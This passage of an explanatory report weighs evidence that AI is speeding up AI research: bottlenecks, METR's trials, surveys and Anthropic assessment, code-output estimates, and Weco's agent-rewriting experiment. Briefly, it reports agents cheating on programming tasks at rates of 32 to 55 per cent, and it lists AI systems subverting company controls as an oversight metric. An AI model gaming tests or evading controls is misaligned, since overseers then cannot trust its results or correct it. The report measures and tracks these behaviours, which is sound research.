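Computing power is another constraint. Researchers have to test their ideas, and by one estimate 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and other work besides final training runs. If good ideas can't make up for a lack of experiments, a shortage of chips will soon limit how much cleverer AI can speed up research. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how far researchers can replace computing power, but their results were inconclusive.

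After METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Davidson (2026) concluded in *Updates from METR report* that extra research labour had already roughly doubled the pace of progress without running into a computing bottleneck. Davidson thinks this rules out the strongest bottleneck views, but not the more plausible view that the limit comes later.

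Some algorithms may also work only in very large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and algorithmic efficiency. With compute at 10, raising efficiency from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising efficiency further adds nothing until compute grows. But developers may have found algorithms that work only at large scale because they were building ever larger models, and they might find other kinds if compute stopped growing.

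Researchers also disagree about how much a shortage of good data would matter. Beren Millidge has argued that most algorithmic progress is progress in data, in which case a shortage could hold up AI progress in general. Ho and colleagues found that most past progress had let developers get more out of the data they had, so a shortage would matter less. In several of Woodside's cases, researchers try to get around a shortage by having models write the training data.

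AI is also likely to help with some parts of model training more than others, so growth can speed up briefly and then stall. Suppose that training a model takes 100 units of computing power, 50 for each of two steps, and AI can improve only the second step. Doubling that step's efficiency cuts the total to 75. Doubling it again gives 62.5, and a third doubling gives about 56. However efficient the second step becomes, the total never falls below 50. The loop might be above the threshold during the first doubling, but it would soon drop below it.

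AlphaEvolve's work on Gemini's training is a real case of this kind. It made one routine 23 per cent faster, which cut total training time by only 1 per cent. The routine must therefore have taken up about a twentieth of the total, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only around 5 per cent.

A component can also have its own limit on improvement. If low-level software already reaches half of a chip's theoretical peak performance, it can be made at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new architectures. Woodside's cases tend to fit this expectation, since the circuits, matrix multiplications and maths answers could all be scored or sorted automatically.

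### Naam's case against an explosion

The futurist Ramez Naam thinks the loop is much further from the threshold. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself, which is all a list of cases can establish. But he estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. He argues that real research is harder than benchmarks and that impressive AI results show sharply diminishing returns. He also argues that developers need exponentially more resources to keep up the present pace because ideas get harder to find, and that they may need better AI just to avoid slowing down.

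Naam cites the model by Cunningham and colleagues, whose own rough figures are a gain of 9 per cent per point and a threshold of 15 per cent, which makes the loop too weak by a factor of less than two. If that threshold is right, a loop 5 to 10 times too weak would mean a gain of only 1.5 to 3 per cent per point. Over 16 points, that would make research about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, compared with the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. It is reasonable to think the real gain is smaller than the reported one, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and their own work is only part of research. How much smaller is much less certain.

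Naam argued, among other things, that there were no signs of acceleration. That argument looked weaker within six weeks, when METR published its assessment of Anthropic. The doubled pace that Davidson took from the assessment suggests that AI capability now adds more to research than Naam allowed, though it doesn't show that the loop has crossed the threshold. Naam said that he could be wrong, that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and that better data were needed.

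Cunningham and colleagues also think the loop is probably too weak now for self-sustaining acceleration, but they don't rule it out in the near future. Their 9 per cent is an average since early 2025, and the gain per point is probably rising. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for the 2025 Claude models. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

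The basic condition also leaves out money. Better AI brings in more revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data, which make the next models better. This loop could push AI past the threshold even if the loop through algorithms is not enough by itself, though Cunningham and colleagues expect the financial loop to work more slowly. It also depends on building data centres to house the chips. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the United States.

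## What trials, surveys and lab data have measured since

How close the feedback loop is to self-sustaining acceleration depends largely on how much AI helps researchers. The fourfold gain that Cunningham and colleagues used came from asking Anthropic's staff. People can badly misjudge how much AI helps them, as METR found in early 2025 when it compared developers' impressions with the time they actually took.

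### Developers with and without AI

METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and randomly chose which of their tasks they could use AI for. Random assignment should have made the two groups of tasks about equally hard, so a difference in working time could be attributed to AI. According to METR researcher Thomas Kwa, AI slowed the developers down by about 20 per cent on average, while they thought it had sped them up by about 20 per cent.

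The slowdown is now mostly of historical interest because the tools dated from the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the developers were maintaining open-source software rather than doing AI research, and Kwa attributes part of the effect to inexperience with AI. The 40-point gap between how much the developers believed AI sped them up and the measured result matters more, because so much later evidence relies on people's own estimates.

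METR ran another trial in late 2025, but Kwa writes that developers came to prefer working with AI so strongly that METR could no longer measure the effect this way. If the people who gain most from AI refuse to work without it, a trial of everyone else will underestimate the gain. METR also expects trials to become more expensive, because tasks done without AI will take increasingly longer than tasks done with it.

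With AI, people take on jobs they would otherwise have skipped. A trial that includes those jobs will show a larger speedup than one limited to work they would have done anyway.

### An agent that rewrites an agent

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) describes an experiment at the company Weco AI in which one AI agent repeatedly rewrote another. The paper defines recursive self-improvement as a loop in which each successful rewrite becomes the agent to be edited in the next round.

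An agent consists of a language model and a "harness", the code that controls what the model tries next, what it remembers and how it checks its work. Only the harness changed in this experiment. Each new version worked on a set of AI R&D tasks, such as training a model to do well on some measure, with a fixed amount of money to spend on each. A second agent then read the code and grades of the earlier versions and proposed another rewrite. The loop kept a rewrite only if it got a better grade than every earlier version.

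Because the budget was fixed, a version couldn't get a better grade by spending more on computing. The grades also came from data that the agent doing the tasks never saw, which made it harder to exploit quirks in the scoring.

Over eight days the second agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the loop kept seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own research agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749. Of two more runs, one kept two rewrites and the other kept four.

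Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on four benchmarks not used in the selection, including a weather-forecasting problem unlike any of the original tasks. The final version matched or beat Weco's agent on all four, but a version from the middle of the run beat the final one on two. On a separate set of programming tasks, the rewritten agents' cheating rate fell from 55 to 32 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for Weco's agent.

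This is much stronger evidence than a case on Woodside's list, because it has a baseline, a budget and a count of the failures. But Weco's human-built agent wrote all the new versions in the main run. When the researchers let one of the improved agents take over as editor, it also found improvements, but the results were too noisy to tell whether it was any better at this than Weco's agent, and more runs would have cost too much. So the researchers showed that an AI can improve a research agent several times in a row, but not that a better agent makes the next improvement come sooner. The language models also stayed the same, which limits how far such a loop could go.

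### What technical workers say

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. It asked them how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI (speed) and how much more useful AI had made their work as a whole (value). A researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week gains a lot of speed, but little value if the project hardly needed a dashboard.

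In METR's survey, the median answer for speed was 3 times. METR asked about value in three ways, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. On one of these questions, respondents put the gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027.

The exact figures are doubtful. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so. Two of the value questions should have had nearly the same answer but didn't. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It found public output for two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial.

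Anthropic's fourfold figure came from a poll of 130 people on the company's Slack. METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys think about the tasks they do now, including those they took on only because AI made them quick. Their answers would then reflect how much faster they work more than how much more value they produce. The median speed gain in METR's own survey was threefold, fairly close to Anthropic's figure.

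Anthropic has also used smaller surveys. In a May 2026 review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) said the survey cited there provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticised the small sample, the coarse questions and how Anthropic had framed them.

### From lines of code to research speed

Counting output doesn't rely on people's own sense of how productive they are. Favaro and Clark reported in *When AI builds itself* that Anthropic merged eight times as much code per contributor per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, where merging means adding finished code to the company's shared code. The figure had been 2.5 times at the end of 2025 and 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026.

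Kwa worked out what this might mean for research. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that AI helps with nothing else. In the Cobb-Douglas model, a standard formula for output that depends on more than one input, research output is then

research output = code^0.5 × other work^0.5

If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or 2.83, which is the researcher uplift. AI progress also depends on computing power, so Kwa used a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that gives researchers' work an exponent of 0.55 and computing power an exponent of 0.45. With computing power unchanged, the R&D speedup is 2.83^0.55, or 1.77.

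Kwa found that the estimated uplift hardly depends on whether extra code can make up for a lack of thinking and planning. Over a wide range of assumptions, it stays between 2.75 and 2.91. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will move their time away from coding, so they can only have produced eight times as much code if AI made them perhaps 23 times faster per hour. That speedup frees a lot of time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, they will spend more time on it, and a much smaller speedup per hour is enough to explain the eightfold rise.

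The result is much more sensitive to whether the new code is as good as the old. AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and they added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it. Kwa takes 1.83 as a rough central estimate. Some of the code may also have little value. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used AI to make things they would never have written by hand, such as a diagram of how all of a project's tasks depend on each other.

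The table applies both discounts to the simple formula. The last row is a hypothetical case in which half of the code left after the first discount is worthless.

| Assumption about the new code | Increase in useful code | Researcher uplift | R&D speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| As good as the old code | 8 | 2.83 | 1.77 |
| 1.83 times as wordy | 4.4 | 2.09 | 1.50 |
| 1.83 times as wordy, and half of it worthless | 2.2 | 1.48 | 1.24 |

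Kwa thinks the true uplift from coding agents is probably around 2.5, though others at METR disagree. Wordiness is unlikely to explain the rise from 2.5 to 8 times, since AI was already writing most of the code by the end of 2025 and the newer models don't seem much wordier. Assuming that AI helps only with coding is pessimistic. If it also made the rest of the work 1.3 times as productive, the uplift in the first row would be 3.22.

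Other counts have similar problems. OpenAI reported that its researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than at any other time since it began tracking in January 2025. The Rundown AI pointed out that they also had more computing power, so nobody can tell how much of the increase was due to agents.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In its assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, METR first examined whether the company's models were improving faster than before, and then how much of the change was due to AI.

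METR spent eleven weeks between August and October studying Anthropic, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models free of charge. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

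METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty within one method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

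Anthropic's unreleased internal models are hard to reconcile with the view that the company made a single leap with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one could argue for that view from public models alone.

METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. Most of its reasons are secret because Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could say when a finding depended on redacted material, but outsiders can't check how it arrived at the 80 per cent. METR also acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence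 had more than one plausible interpretation.

Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's. In August the company had said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same document. Its central estimate there was just under 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

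### Was it really AI?

Anthropic's models may have started improving faster because of a new training method. In November 2026, nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, that OpenAI's models had started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Developers train these with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Coding agents were too weak at that time to have caused the speedup. Anthropic's pace also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025, and nostalgebraist asked why its speedup shouldn't have the same explanation as OpenAI's.

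The 2024 part of this is well supported. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models. The objection could also help explain why METR's estimate drops to 1.4 when all developers are included, since some had already sped up during METR's baseline period.

METR accepts that other factors probably contributed in late 2025, but thinks AI is the main reason for the faster pace now. It is also confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. That doesn't rule out nostalgebraist's explanation, which is better use of the same compute. The rest of METR's case is redacted. Progress at OpenAI would be a useful test, because its researchers also use coding agents heavily. If agents can double the pace of progress, OpenAI's progress should speed up a second time.

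In a milder criticism, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that it also fits a one-off jump with Mythos followed by progress at 1.6 to 1.7 times the old rate, which is still a considerable acceleration. dprkay also noted that two of the eleven Anthropic researchers METR quoted had mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor.

METR's estimate is also hard to reconcile with Kwa's. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) asked how much more productive researchers would have to be for AI to double the overall pace. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If growth in compute hasn't sped up, algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast, and Cotra allows for a factor of 2 to 3. If researchers and experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, researchers' productivity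 must have risen by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the increase might by now be about 10 times. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and didn't see the redacted evidence.

Anthropic's staff have informally reported a gain of about 12 times, which fits METR's estimate, but Kwa's figure of 2.8, from code written only a few months earlier, is too low to fit. AI's help may have grown enormously over the summer, code counts may miss most of that help, or METR may have overestimated either the acceleration or AI's part in it. Greenblatt, whose formula Kwa used, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

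Naam, who thinks the loop is far from the threshold, objects to relying on benchmarks at all. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based estimates of the longest tasks AI can do reliably with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks done successfully 80 per cent of the time, Naam finds that the benchmark estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports from the same OpenAI data that agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models.

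A gap of that kind doesn't rule out faster progress, since AI could be much worse at real work than at benchmarks and still be improving at both twice as fast as before. But Naam also finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents could handle grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trends implied. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks and may not carry over to the messier work that makes up much of research. Naam has no comparable data from Anthropic because the company hasn't published any. He calls its redactions irresponsible for a company that says AI may soon double its pace of progress.

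### Fourteen measures

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, had proposed in March that companies collect this sort of data routinely. They list 14 measures of how far AI has taken over AI R&D, how fast AI is progressing and how well people can still oversee the work. Some are familiar, such as benchmarks, controlled comparisons of people with AI, and staff surveys. Others come from a company's ordinary records:

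- the number of researchers, and how they divide their time
- how the company distributes its computing power among different uses
- the share of R&D spending that goes on capital, such as computers, instead of people
- how often staff use AI in high-stakes decisions
- what AI systems have permission to do
- how often AI systems subvert the company's controls, and how many AI errors get past human reviewers

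Chan and colleagues don't think any one of these is reliable by itself. For example, if AI played a growing part in high-stakes decisions while reviewers were finding more defects in its work, the combination would be much more worrying than either trend alone.

Most of these measures describe a whole organisation and can fall as well as rise, whereas Woodside's list can only grow. Records of how researchers spend their time could show whether people are becoming less involved in developing AI, as Woodside expected, and whether they are moving from writing code to checking agents' work. The measures also include failures, and they could show whether AI is speeding up safety research as much as capabilities research.

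But companies hold most of the data. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting and perhaps publish industry-wide totals, and that outside researchers estimate staff numbers and the use of computing power from public sources. OpenAI has begun to publish some of this data in *Research acceleration* (2026), which covers its use of agents, how its researchers spend their time, and the code and experiments they produce.
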